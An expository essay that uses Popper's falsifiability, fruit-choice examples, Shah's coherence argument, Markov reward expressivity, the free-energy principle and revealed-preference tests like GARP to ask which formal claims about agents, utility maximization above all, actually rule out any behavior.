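# Tests for whether a formal claim about agents has content

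## What a formal claim about agents must rule out

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a robot, or a piece of software. Researchers have proved many theorems about agents in this sense, for example that a consistent agent maximizes a utility function, or that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls. Some of these conclusions sound like discoveries but are also true of a stone, under the same definitions that make them true of a person. The mathematics may be correct, but nobody can learn from such a conclusion how a person differs from a stone, or what either will do next.

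Checking a claim for this defect requires four terms. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it might face, including histories that never occur. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent maximizes a utility function if it always chooses an option whose outcome has the highest number available, or the highest average number when chance affects the outcome.

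Testing a claim also requires a few simple systems to try it on. Four cover most cases. A rock does the same thing whatever happens around it. A thermostat responds to one measured quantity and pushes it toward a set value. A lookup table stores an output for each possible input sequence, so a large enough table can reproduce any behavior without computing anything beyond the lookup. A random policy chooses among the available actions with equal probability.

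If a claim about agents also holds of a rock, it does not distinguish a person from that rock, but it can still have content. For example, "it weighs more than a gram" is true of all people and most rocks but false of most feathers. To show that a claim is empty, one has to show that nothing could violate it.

### Content as prohibition

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959) proposed to judge how much a statement conveys about the world by how much it forbids, writing of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say." "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so a listener learns nothing from it about tomorrow's weather. Popper defines a theory's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, which are the possible observation reports that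 contradict it. This class is empty for a tautology and contains every possible report for a self-contradiction, which is true in no possible world. Scientific theories lie between these extremes, and those that forbid more have more content.

A theory gets its content only from the cases it rules out. A lecturer who shows that utility maximization fits shoppers, pigeons and chess players has listed only cases it permits, and a longer list would add no content. To show that the theory has content, the lecturer would have to describe a shopper whom it would not fit.

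Only some pairs of theories can be ranked by content. Popper calls one theory more falsifiable than another when its class of potential falsifiers includes all of the other's and some more. He illustrates this with orbits. "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" forbids everything that "all planets move in circles" forbids, and it also forbids an oval orbit for a moon. But "all planets move in circles" cannot be ranked against "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses", where a circle counts as an ellipse. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute only the claim about planets, while a moon on an egg-shaped path would refute only the claim about ellipses, so neither class of falsifiers contains the other.

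Counting falsifiers does not, in general, help to compare how much content claims have, because the classes of falsifiers are infinite and all the same size. Popper thought that putting all statements on one numerical scale requires an arbitrary element from outside logic. Miller (2014), who defends Popper's philosophy, still lists the representation of logical content among its unsolved problems in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*. Economists have nevertheless gone ahead with numerical measures, most recently Einsiedler (2026) in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*.

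A statement without empirical content can still be meaningful and useful. Popper meant his criterion to separate empirical statements from other meaningful ones, and he complained that readers kept mistaking it for a test of meaning. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) recasts his idea in mathematical logic and points out that economists value some theories of fair division that no observation could refute, because those theories prescribe rather than describe. Much of decision theory also gives advice. But advice must still rule out some conduct, because nobody can follow advice that no conduct could go against.

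### The theorem and the claim

A theorem is a logical truth because its conclusion follows from its hypotheses in any world. No observation can conflict with it, so by Popper's standard every theorem, including Pythagoras's, has zero content. Popper quotes Einstein's remark that mathematical statements are certain only in so far as they do not refer to reality. Saying that a theorem about agents "has no content" is therefore not a criticism of it, since the same is true of every theorem. The test for content applies instead to the claim about the world that somebody makes using the theorem.

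One way to give a formal claim about agents content is to assert that a theorem's hypotheses hold of an actual system. It is a theorem that if an agent's choices among a few fruits never form a cycle, then the fruits can be numbered so that the agent always takes the one with the higher number. Stating this theorem rules out nothing an agent might do. But the claim that a particular robot's choices never form a cycle could be shown false by watching the robot choose for an afternoon.

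Restating a formal conclusion in ordinary words can add claims that the proof doesn't support. For example, a proof about a robot that takes apples may show that "there is a function that the robot's choices maximize". If this is restated as "the robot wants something", a listener will expect the robot to still take apples tomorrow, to go to some trouble for them, and perhaps to resist anyone who takes them away. None of this follows from the existence of the function, so anyone who prefers the everyday wording needs a further argument for what it adds.

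Claims of either kind can fail because the conclusion is true of everything. If a system's purpose is defined as any description of what it does, then every system has a purpose, including a stone lying on the ground. One sign of this problem is that the proof still holds when the hypotheses are removed.

A claim can also fail because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. In logic, "every A is B" is true when there are no As. Suppose a theorem concerns agents that draw all the logical consequences of their beliefs at once. No physical system does this, so a theorem with the opposite conclusion would be just as true of the physical world. The usual defense is that real agents meet the hypotheses approximately. That may be a good defense, but it needs a separate proof that the conclusion still holds when the hypotheses are met only approximately.

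The conclusion may also only restate a definition. If an economist defines "she prefers apples to bananas" as "she takes the apple when she could have the banana", the law that people choose what they prefer follows from the definition alone. The conclusion may exclude something, but the hypothesis already excluded the same thing. The line between restating a definition and proving a substantive result is not sharp, because no valid conclusion goes beyond its premises. Popper defines the logical content of a statement as the class of its non-tautological consequences, so a statement never has more content than the one it is derived from. Yet few people would call Pythagoras's theorem a mere restatement of Euclid's axioms. The objection has force when the proof only replaces a word with its definition, and how much more a proof must do is a matter of judgment.

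### A choice among three fruits

Suppose an agent must take one fruit from each of three pairs, offered one after another: apple or banana, banana or cherry, cherry or apple. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choices. The claim under test is that the agent maximizes a utility function that assigns a different number to each fruit.

| Apple or banana | Banana or cherry | Cherry or apple | Ranking of the fruits |
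|---|---|---|---|
| apple | banana | apple | apple, banana, cherry |
| apple | cherry | apple | apple, cherry, banana |
| banana | banana | apple | banana, apple, cherry |
| banana | banana | cherry | banana, cherry, apple |
| apple | cherry | cherry | cherry, apple, banana |
| banana | cherry | cherry | cherry, banana, apple |
| apple | banana | cherry | none (a circle) |
| banana | cherry | apple | none (a circle) |

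Six patterns fit the claim. In each of them, one fruit wins both its comparisons, another wins one and the last wins none, so the numbers 2, 1 and 0 work as utilities. In the remaining two patterns, every fruit wins once. For example, if apple is chosen over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, then apple's utility would have to be higher than banana's, banana's higher than cherry's and cherry's higher than apple's, which is impossible. Patterns without such cycles are called transitive. The claim allows the six transitive patterns and forbids the other two, so it has some content, but not much.

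The same claim rules out a larger share of patterns when there are more fruits, because the agent has more chances to violate it. With *n* fruits there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible patterns. Each transitive pattern corresponds to one ranking of the fruits, so the claim allows *n*! of them. With four fruits, it allows 24 of the 64 patterns. With five, it allows 120 of 1,024, or about 12 percent, and with ten it allows roughly one in ten million.

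These counts would be the same if the claim were only that the agent chooses according to some ranking of the fruits, because any utility numbers in the right order represent that ranking equally well. Chambers and colleagues find more generally that someone who observes choices among pairs can test whether the choices are transitive, but not whether they come from a utility function. The published version of *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014) therefore defines the empirical content of a theory as the least restrictive theory that observation cannot distinguish from it. For utility maximization over fruits, that is the theory that the agent chooses according to some ranking of them.

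The ban on equal numbers, however, matters a great deal. Without it, an agent with the same utility for all three fruits could take either fruit from any pair and still maximize, so all eight patterns would be allowed. Chambers and colleagues treat this as a question of what an observer can record. Two patterns refute the claim if taking the apple shows that the agent likes the apple more than the banana, but no series of choices can refute it if taking the apple shows only that the agent likes the apple at least as much. One therefore has to settle what a choice shows before asking what a claim rules out.

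Chambers and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from this, that the only statements that capture empirical content are those saying that some finite combination of positive observations never occurs. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) objects that this is too strong, because a single S that is not W refutes "every S is W", provided observers can establish that it is not W. The fruit example works on either view, since the observer sees all three choices and each one settles which fruit the agent ranks higher.

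### The test systems at the fruit stand

A random chooser takes each fruit in a pair with probability one half, so its eight possible patterns of choices are equally likely. Six of them are transitive, so it passes three times in four. Seeing an agent pass with three fruits is therefore weak evidence that it ranks fruits at all. The random policy maximizes no such utility, since a maximizer would never take the worse fruit, but its record of three choices can still pass. If the same three pairs are shown twice, the random chooser passes only if it produces a transitive pattern and then repeats it exactly, which happens 6 times in 64.

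A lookup table passes whenever its entries are transitive. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible tables, six of which pass. A table can copy the choices of any agent that answers each pair in a fixed way, so a record of choices cannot distinguish a person who enjoys apples from a table that lists "apple" for the same pairs. The claim is about behavior, and reading it as a claim about mechanism adds something it does not state.

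Suppose a device built like a thermostat has a scale and a set weight of 140 grams, and grasps whichever of two fruits is nearer to that weight. An apple of 180 grams, a banana of 120 and a cherry of 8 are 40, 20 and 132 grams away from it. The device ranks banana over apple over cherry and maximizes the negative of the distance, so it passes. It also passes at any other setting, unless two fruits are equally far from the set weight. Any device that scores each fruit separately and takes the one with the higher score passes, however crude the score.

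A careful shopper, by contrast, can violate the claim. Suppose she chooses whichever of two fruits is better on at least two of three criteria. On taste she ranks them apple, banana, cherry; on price banana, cherry, apple; and on how well they keep cherry, apple, banana. She chooses the apple over the banana (taste, keeping), the banana over the cherry (taste, price) and the cherry over the apple (price, keeping), so her choices form a cycle. The claim therefore excludes a shopper who has a reason for every choice, even though a weighing machine satisfies it. It does forbid something, but it does not separate agents from other things.

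The rock's counterpart is a fixed device that always takes the left-hand item. When offered apple | banana, then banana | cherry, then cherry | apple, it takes the apple, the banana and the cherry. These choices form a cycle, so the device fails the test. It seems satisfying that a mechanism whose choices don't depend on the fruit does not maximize a utility over fruits.

But suppose someone describes the same three choices by naming the outcomes "left" and "right". The device has now chosen left all three times, so if left has utility 1 and right has utility 0, it maximizes utility every time. The device hasn't changed, but the description has been relabeled. A relabeling changes which names the states or outcomes have, or how finely they are told apart.

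The renamed claim, "it maximizes a utility over sides", has content because it allows only two patterns, always left and always right, and forbids the other six. With the fruits laid out as above, these two patterns are the circles in the table, so the claim about sides allows exactly the patterns that the claim about fruits forbids. Neither claim's falsifiers include the other's, so they can't be ranked in Popper's sense, just like the claims about circles and ellipses. A theorist who says only that the device "maximizes some utility", and decides between fruits and sides after seeing the choices, can accommodate all eight patterns, so that claim has no content. Fine individuation, which here would count an apple taken over a banana as a different outcome from an apple taken over a cherry, allows all eight even if the theorist adopts it before seeing the choices.

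In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) permits a theorist to change a definition but treats the result as a new theory, which needs examining from the start. He accepts an added assumption only if the theory forbids more with it than without it. In the fruit stand example, "the side on which a fruit lies makes no difference to the agent" is such an assumption. By itself it forbids none of the eight patterns, because each pair appears in only one arrangement. "It maximizes some utility, over fruits or over sides" forbids none either, but together they forbid the two circles. Chambers and colleagues show that hypotheses taken jointly can have more empirical content than the sum of their separate contents. It is therefore a mistake to reject a claim merely because it forbids nothing alone, or to credit it with what its companion contributes.

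### Three questions to ask of a claim

The checks used on the fruit example carry over to any formal claim about agents.

- Does the claim hold of a rock, a thermostat, a lookup table or a random policy? If it holds of all four, look for anything of which it does not hold. If it holds of none, look for some actual system that meets its hypotheses, since there may not be one.
- What behavior does it rule out? The answer should be a concrete pattern that an observer could record, such as the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple. Where the patterns are finite in number, count the forbidden ones. Then see whether the hypotheses, with their definitions written out, had already ruled out the same patterns in nearly the same words.
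- Does the conclusion depend on how states or outcomes are labeled? Rename them, merge some, split others, and run the claim again. If the verdict changes, whoever makes the claim has to say which labels count, and why, before looking at what the system does.

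## The claim that every agent maximizes a utility function

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The usual justification is a theorem about lotteries, or options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never form a cycle, a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes which of the two it prefers. Then one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

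These conditions exclude some preferences, so the claim that a particular investor meets them has content. People often replace this claim with a looser one, that every agent, or every intelligent agent, maximizes some utility function. The looser claim doesn't specify what the outcomes are, and if they can be entire histories, any behavior is consistent with it.

### A utility function for any policy

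The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. The function assigns 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one the policy takes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy produces a history with utility 1 whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No other policy can do better because 1 is the highest utility any history has.

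One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If the history in which it twitches at every step gets utility 1 and all others get 0, the robot is a perfect maximizer. A rock, which always does nothing, maximizes the function that rewards doing nothing. A utility function can be constructed the same way for a thermostat or any lookup table.

Shah's own version differs slightly, awarding a point for each step where the agent takes the policy's action and adding up the points. This can go wrong when an action ends the history early. Suppose a machine's policy is to hum for the first minute, switch itself off in the second, and hum in any later minute if it is still running. Following the policy earns two points. If the machine can run for ten minutes and hums through the second minute instead of switching off, it misses one point but earns eight more in the remaining minutes, for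 a total of nine. The policy is therefore not optimal under its own scoring. Assigning 1 or 0 to whole histories avoids the problem, because any history that contains a deviation gets 0.

Nobody can use this utility function to predict the policy, because writing the function down requires knowing the policy already.

### Policies that toss coins

Shah also gives the example of an agent whose action for every history is generated randomly. If the random draws happen once, before the agent starts, the agent is still a deterministic lookup table, so the recipe applies to it.

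A policy that chooses at random, drawing afresh at every step, is optimal only if the actions it chooses between are tied for best. Suppose that after some history one action leads to an expected utility of *x* and the other to *y*. An agent that takes the first with probability *p* has an expected utility of *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. This average lies between *x* and *y*, so it equals the larger of them only if the agent always takes the better action or if *x* = *y*.

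The random policy mixes all available actions after every history, so it maximizes only utility functions under which the choice of action never affects the agent's expected utility. The simplest is a constant function, which assigns every history the same number. Every policy maximizes a constant function, so it doesn't distinguish the random policy from the rock. It also can't represent the probabilities with which an agent randomizes, because the two actions must have equal expected utility whether the agent takes the left-hand one nine times in ten or tosses a fair coin.

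Strictly speaking, then, the claim is true of all four test systems. A stricter version would require a utility function under which the agent's policy scores higher than every policy that would behave differently. The random policy fails this version, because every other policy does equally well under any utility function the random policy maximizes. Every deterministic policy still passes, so the stricter version rules out only randomizing.

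### How finely to tell outcomes apart

Shah's construction works because it can treat two histories as different outcomes even if they end in the same place. Describing outcomes finely allowed all eight patterns at the fruit stand for the same reason. Each of the six finely described outcomes appears in only one pair, so any pattern is optimal if the three outcomes the agent takes have utility 1 and the three it leaves have utility 0.

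Philosophers argued about fine individuation decades before Shah's post. John Broome discussed it in the early 1990s with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because climbing frightens him, and he prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying home, because staying home when he could have climbed would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can answer that "staying home after turning down the mountains" and "staying home after turning down Rome" are different outcomes, and that he ranks the first below climbing and the second above Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them don't form a cycle.

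Maurice's answer is reasonable, but anyone accused of inconsistency can give one like it. James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), warned that distinguishing options this finely threatens to make the axioms of decision theory trivial. If someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, the choices don't form a cycle if Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y count as different options because they are available at different times and alongside different alternatives. No behavior could then reveal intransitive preferences. Even a trader who pays a penny for each swap, from apple to banana to cherry and back to apple, maximizes a utility function that ranks bananas highest at the first swap, cherries at the second and apples at the third.

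Redescribing outcomes can also remove apparent violations of the conditions on lotteries. In a well-known problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. But if "nothing, after turning down a certain million" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", both preferences fit utilities of 1.2 for $5 million, 1 for $1 million, 0 for plain nothing and −2 for nothing after turning down a certain million.

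Broome's remedy was to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, and the day of the week normally would not. This gives the claim content again, because relabeling can no longer remove the penny-paying trader's cycle. But the content comes from a judgment about which preferences are reasonable, and the axioms don't supply that judgment. Dreier instead suggested asking people whether they were distinguishing the outcomes when they chose. If a shopper says that an apple is just an apple to her, and her choices still form a cycle, she is inconsistent. This test rules out certain combinations of choices and answers, but it can't be applied to a rock or a thermostat, which give no answers.

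### Utility over states of the world

Another way to stop histories from counting as outcomes is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single time. How much behavior this rules out depends on what the description of a state includes. Suppose a robot enters a room where a lamp is either off or on. It can flip the switch once or leave it alone, so it has four deterministic policies. Suppose also that it maximizes a utility function over final states, and that two final states can have equal utility only if their descriptions imply that the robot could never choose between them.

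| Policy | Lamp found off | Lamp found on | If the state is "on" or "off" | If the state also records how the lamp was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | stays off | stays on | forbidden | allowed |
| Always flip the switch | turns on | turns off | forbidden | allowed |
| Make sure the lamp is on | turns on | stays on | allowed | allowed |
| Make sure the lamp is off | stays off | turns off | allowed | allowed |

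With two possible states, lamp on and lamp off, the claim rules out half the policies. One of these is to always leave the switch alone, as a rock would. This version of the claim excludes the rock because a rock prefers neither state. Observing behavior from only one starting state is not enough to refute the claim, because a rock in a dark room behaves just like a robot that prefers the room dark. The two behave differently only when the lamp starts on.

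With the record added, there are four possible final states. A lamp found off and left off is now a different state from a lamp found on and turned off, so a utility function can favor leaving the lamp alone in both cases. All four policies are allowed again. Real rooms contain such records, such as warm bulbs, worn switches and the robot's memory. A more complete snapshot of the world contains more information about its history.

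Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have a utility function over snapshots, and adds that such functions can't capture everything people care about. In the discussion of his post, he also doubted that switching to world states would rescue the claim unless the states were very coarse and covered only the features that matter to humans. The lamp example supports him, because the decision to describe the room by its lamp alone is what rules out two of the policies.

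### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards, usually relies on the related restriction that the reward function is Markov. This means that the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step.

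The restriction still allows every policy that chooses its action by looking only at the current state, because such a policy maximizes the Markov reward that is 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other. This is Shah's step-by-step scoring again, and early stopping is not a problem for it in an environment that never ends. The rock, the thermostat and a lookup table with one entry per state therefore all still count as maximizers. The new constraint is on acting differently in the same state at different times. If twitching left is strictly better than twitching right the first time a robot is in some state, it is strictly better every time, because the prospects from that state are the same. A robot that alternates between left and right can therefore be optimal only if the two are tied, unless the state description includes which way it twitched last.

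In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied the broader question of whether a designer can always use a Markov reward to convey a task to an agent. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. They proved that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

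One of their inexpressible tasks is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all the others, because the reward can depend only on the agent's position and current move, while whether the agent has kept to one direction depends on all its moves together.

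A smaller example shows why. It has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that uses a different action in each state. Suppose for simplicity that the agent visits both states in turn whatever it does. Taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second must earn more reward than taking action 1 in both, so action 2 must earn more than action 1 in the second state. But taking action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second must earn more than taking action 2 in both, so action 1 must earn more than action 2 in the second state. No reward function satisfies both requirements. Abel and colleagues note that any reward function that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

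Their remaining example has just one acceptable policy, which differs from a rival only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates the example and explains that no reward can therefore give the acceptable policy a higher value than the rival. This failure is less interesting because the two policies lead to exactly the same behavior, so an observer who records only what happens can treat them as one.

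Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure that takes any task of the three kinds in a finite environment and either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they gave a counterexample for each kind of task but no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible. It also examines other tasks that Markov rewards cannot express, including some that involve multiple objectives or risk aversion.

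These results limit what a designer can ask for with a reward. They count far less against the claim that one particular robot maximizes a reward, since a robot has a single policy, and the excluded tasks, apart from the one with the unreachable state, concern how several policies compare. The claim has more content if the same reward must work in more than one environment. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them. So if a theorist has to keep the same function when the robot moves to a new environment, the robot's behavior there can refute the theorist's claim.

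### Simple utility functions

The function that rewards exactly the twitches an irregular robot makes may take pages to write down. Ronny Fernandez, in a 2019 reply to Shah, proposed taking this length into account. He counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior does so by modeling it as a maximizer of expected utility. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of each movement and picks the best. The robot is therefore not goal-directed by this test, though a good chess program might be.

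Limiting the length of a utility function's description rules out much of what an agent could do. An agent that makes 100 yes-or-no choices can produce 2^100, or about 10^30, different records of its choices. About two million descriptions have 20 or fewer binary digits. If each describes a utility function that singles out one record, the claim that the agent maximizes one of these functions allows at most about two million records, fewer than one in 10^23.

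Requiring the utility function to be simple would not by itself exclude the twitching robot, however. "The number of twitches" is a very simple function, and a robot that can only twitch or rest maximizes it by twitching. Fernandez's proposal excludes the robot because it compares the utility-function explanation with a mechanical one, and the mechanical one is shorter.

The result also depends on the programming language. For any record, somebody could invent a language in which the matching utility function has a one-letter name. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed 20 digits, which can be enough to change the result for short records. A theorist therefore has to fix the language in advance, along with the labels of the outcomes.

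In Fernandez's second version, a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximizer is that observer's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. The definition then describes what the observer knows about the laptop, and an engineer looking at the same laptop gets a different answer.

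### Losses and training

Some defenders of the claim say, more practically, that a utility maximizer will not hand over an unlimited amount of money for nothing. This rules out the trader who pays a penny per swap forever, but not the rock or the twitching robot, which own nothing and accept no trades. It also rules out some sensible people. Shah replied that he might give away all his money to someone who would spend it better, or whose happiness he values.

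The ban on wasting resources is more useful once someone specifies the resource. A bacterium that swims to find food has limited energy, and a biologist can claim that it will not use energy on a detour that gains it nothing. Observations under a microscope could show that this claim is false. Its content comes from biology, because biologists have identified energy as the resource the bacterium needs to conserve.

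Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah by turning the claim into one about how agents change. An agent that cares about something and loses it through inconsistent choices has a reason to become more consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) cautiously describes this as a pressure greater than zero on systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed, which excludes the rock. But because the strength of the pressure is unspecified, an agent could stay inconsistent for as long as anyone watches it without contradicting the claim. An observer could refute the prediction only if it included a rate or a deadline.

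Training may give firmer grounds for thinking that a system cares about outcomes. In a recent exchange in the comments under Shah's post, one participant objected that the construction misses how the argument was meant to work. Trainers who grade an AI system on its results will give low grades to strategies that run in circles, and evolution does much the same to animals. A preference for circular trades for their own sake may be mathematically possible, the participant argued, but training would remove it. Another participant replied that the argument must first establish that the system cares about outcomes before it can derive anything from that. He thought that training on results is a good way to establish this first part, but that the mathematics of expected utility does not establish it.

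"A system trained for long enough on these tasks, with these grades, will not trade in circles" is a claim that a laboratory could test and find false. It doesn't cover untrained systems, and it is less reliable for situations unlike those in training. It also depends on what the trainers grade. If they rewarded circular trading, the same process would produce systems that trade in circles. The utility theorem contributes little to the prediction, since someone who knows the tasks and the grades could make it without mentioning utility.

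### Utility and free energy as frameworks

Other defenders of the claim accept that it rules nothing out but deny that this is a fault. They see "maximizes a utility function" as a notation, like a coordinate system, and think people should judge it by its convenience.

Shah describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing an agent's choice from every pair of ten outcomes takes 45 entries, but if its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent meets the theorem's conditions, ten numbers are enough to work out its choice between any two lotteries.

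Critics can answer that the description is compact only because the conditions exclude so much. An agent with cyclic choices has no ranking, so its choices can only be described by listing them all. A notation that can describe every agent does not shorten the description. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals and then takes one of two actions, ten times over. A complete policy lists an action for each of 699,050 histories. Shah's utility function assigns a number to each of 1,048,576 complete histories, so it is longer than the list it is meant to summarize.

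Dreier made a similar point about the theorem as a source of advice. Telling a person to maximize expected utility amounts to telling her to obey the axioms. If she obeys them, she is already maximizing expected utility, and if she violates them, no utility function represents her preferences, so she has no such quantity to maximize. The advice to obey the axioms has content only if something limits how finely she may distinguish outcomes.

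The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the 2000s onward, has attracted the same defense on a larger scale. According to the principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. Let *s* be what the system senses, *p* a probability model of its sensations and their hidden causes, and *q* the system's implicit estimate of those causes. The free energy is then

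*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far *q* is from the best estimate that the model allows, and is never negative. The first term is the surprise, which is large when the model gives the sensation a low probability. A system can lower its free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses what the model makes probable.

If a theorist may choose *p* after watching the system, the claim that the system minimizes surprise rules out no more than Shah's construction does. For any deterministic policy in a predictable environment, the theorist can assign probability 1 to the sensations it leads to. The policy's surprise is then −ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. Even a stone on a beach minimizes surprise very well under a model in which beach stones are probably close to air temperature, because it stays close to that temperature.

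Friston and other defenders reply that the free-energy principle is a principle, not a hypothesis, so it is a mistake to ask for an observation that would falsify it. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which rules out no motion until a physicist writes down the energies of a particular system, such as a pendulum. In their view, the testable claims are the more specific theories that researchers build with the principle. One is predictive coding, according to which the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on mainly the errors in its predictions.

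The comparison with physics is fair, and critics use it too. A pendulum that swings as calculated supports the physicist's account of the forces on it. Likewise, a recording of prediction errors in the visual cortex supports predictive coding, but not the free-energy principle, which is consistent with the opposite result too. Some mathematical versions of the principle do exclude some systems, because they assume a particular kind of statistical boundary between a system's inside and outside. Anyone who applies them to a brain has to check that it has such a boundary.

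## Theories of choice measured against random choosers

Utility maximization rules out some behavior once a theorist fixes the outcomes, for example as quantities of food or amounts of money. How much it rules out depends on the choices people face. With three fruits, one can list every pattern of choices and count the ones the theory rules out, but a shopper with money to spend can choose from infinitely many baskets. Economists have therefore simulated consumers who choose at random and recorded how often these consumers pass the tests that real consumers pass.

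### Random shoppers and the law of demand

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) showed that even consumers who choose at random buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, as the law of demand predicts. Suppose many shoppers each have $12 to spend on apples and bananas, which cost $1 apiece. Each shopper picks at random from the baskets that cost exactly $12. On average they spend half their money on each fruit, so they buy 6 apples and 6 bananas. If the price of apples doubles, they still spend an average of $6 on apples, but $6 now buys only 3.

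Part of this drop occurs because the price rise has made the shoppers poorer. We can remove that part by giving them enough extra money to afford their old average basket, which now costs $18. They then spend an average of $9 on apples, which buys 4.5, still fewer than 6. These shoppers have no preference between the fruits, so the remaining drop comes from the budget line, which now offers fewer apples for each banana given up.

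The law of demand has content, since a market where people bought more apples as the price rose would refute it. But economists who see market demand fall as prices rise can't conclude that anyone in the market maximizes utility. For that, they need to check whether one shopper's purchases are consistent with each other.

### A consistency test for budgets

The standard check is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which the economist Hal Varian introduced in 1982. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) defines it as follows. Let *p*ₜ be the prices in week *t* and *q*ₜ the basket the shopper buys that week, so that *p*ₜ*q*ₜ is what she spends. If *p*ₜ*q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ*q*ₛ, she could have afforded basket *q*ₛ in week *t* but bought *q*ₜ, so she has revealed a preference for *q*ₜ over *q*ₛ. A chain of such preferences also reveals a preference for the first basket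 over the last. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for *q*ₜ over *q*ₛ in either way, then *p*ₛ*q*ₛ ≤ *p*ₛ*q*ₜ, meaning that *q*ₜ cost at least as much as *q*ₛ in the week she bought *q*ₛ.

Suppose a shopper spends $12 in each of two weeks. In the first week apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and she buys 5 apples and 2 bananas. In the second week apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 bananas. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for only $9, so she preferred the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second week. No utility function under which more fruit is better can fit both purchases.

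The two budget lines cross at 4 apples and 4 bananas. Ignoring ties, a shopper violates GARP only if she buys more than 4 apples in the week when apples are expensive and more than 4 bananas in the week when bananas are expensive.

Now suppose she has $30 in the second week, with that week's prices unchanged. Every basket that uses up the $30 would have cost at least $15 in the first week, when she had only $12. Her first purchase therefore doesn't show how she ranks the second basket, so any pair of purchases satisfies GARP. The same is true whenever two budget lines don't cross. This is a practical problem with household data, because a family's total spending can grow from year to year while relative prices barely change.

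By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the shopper could have been maximizing some utility function under which she always wants a little more of something. This last condition excludes the constant function, which would fit any purchases.

The theorem also shows that some assumptions add no content. If any such function fits the purchases, so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave. Concavity, which economists often explain as a taste for balanced baskets, therefore rules out no further purchases. Crawford and De Rock give another example. Economists sometimes assume that a shopper's spending on each good moves along a straight line as her income rises. This excludes some behavior that GARP allows if the line must pass through zero, but if the line can start anywhere, it excludes nothing more unless the data include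 two weeks with proportional prices.

### How often random shoppers fail

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's random consumers to measure how demanding the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is. He simulated random purchases from the budgets in actual consumption data and recorded how often they violated GARP. If random choosers usually pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of consistency.

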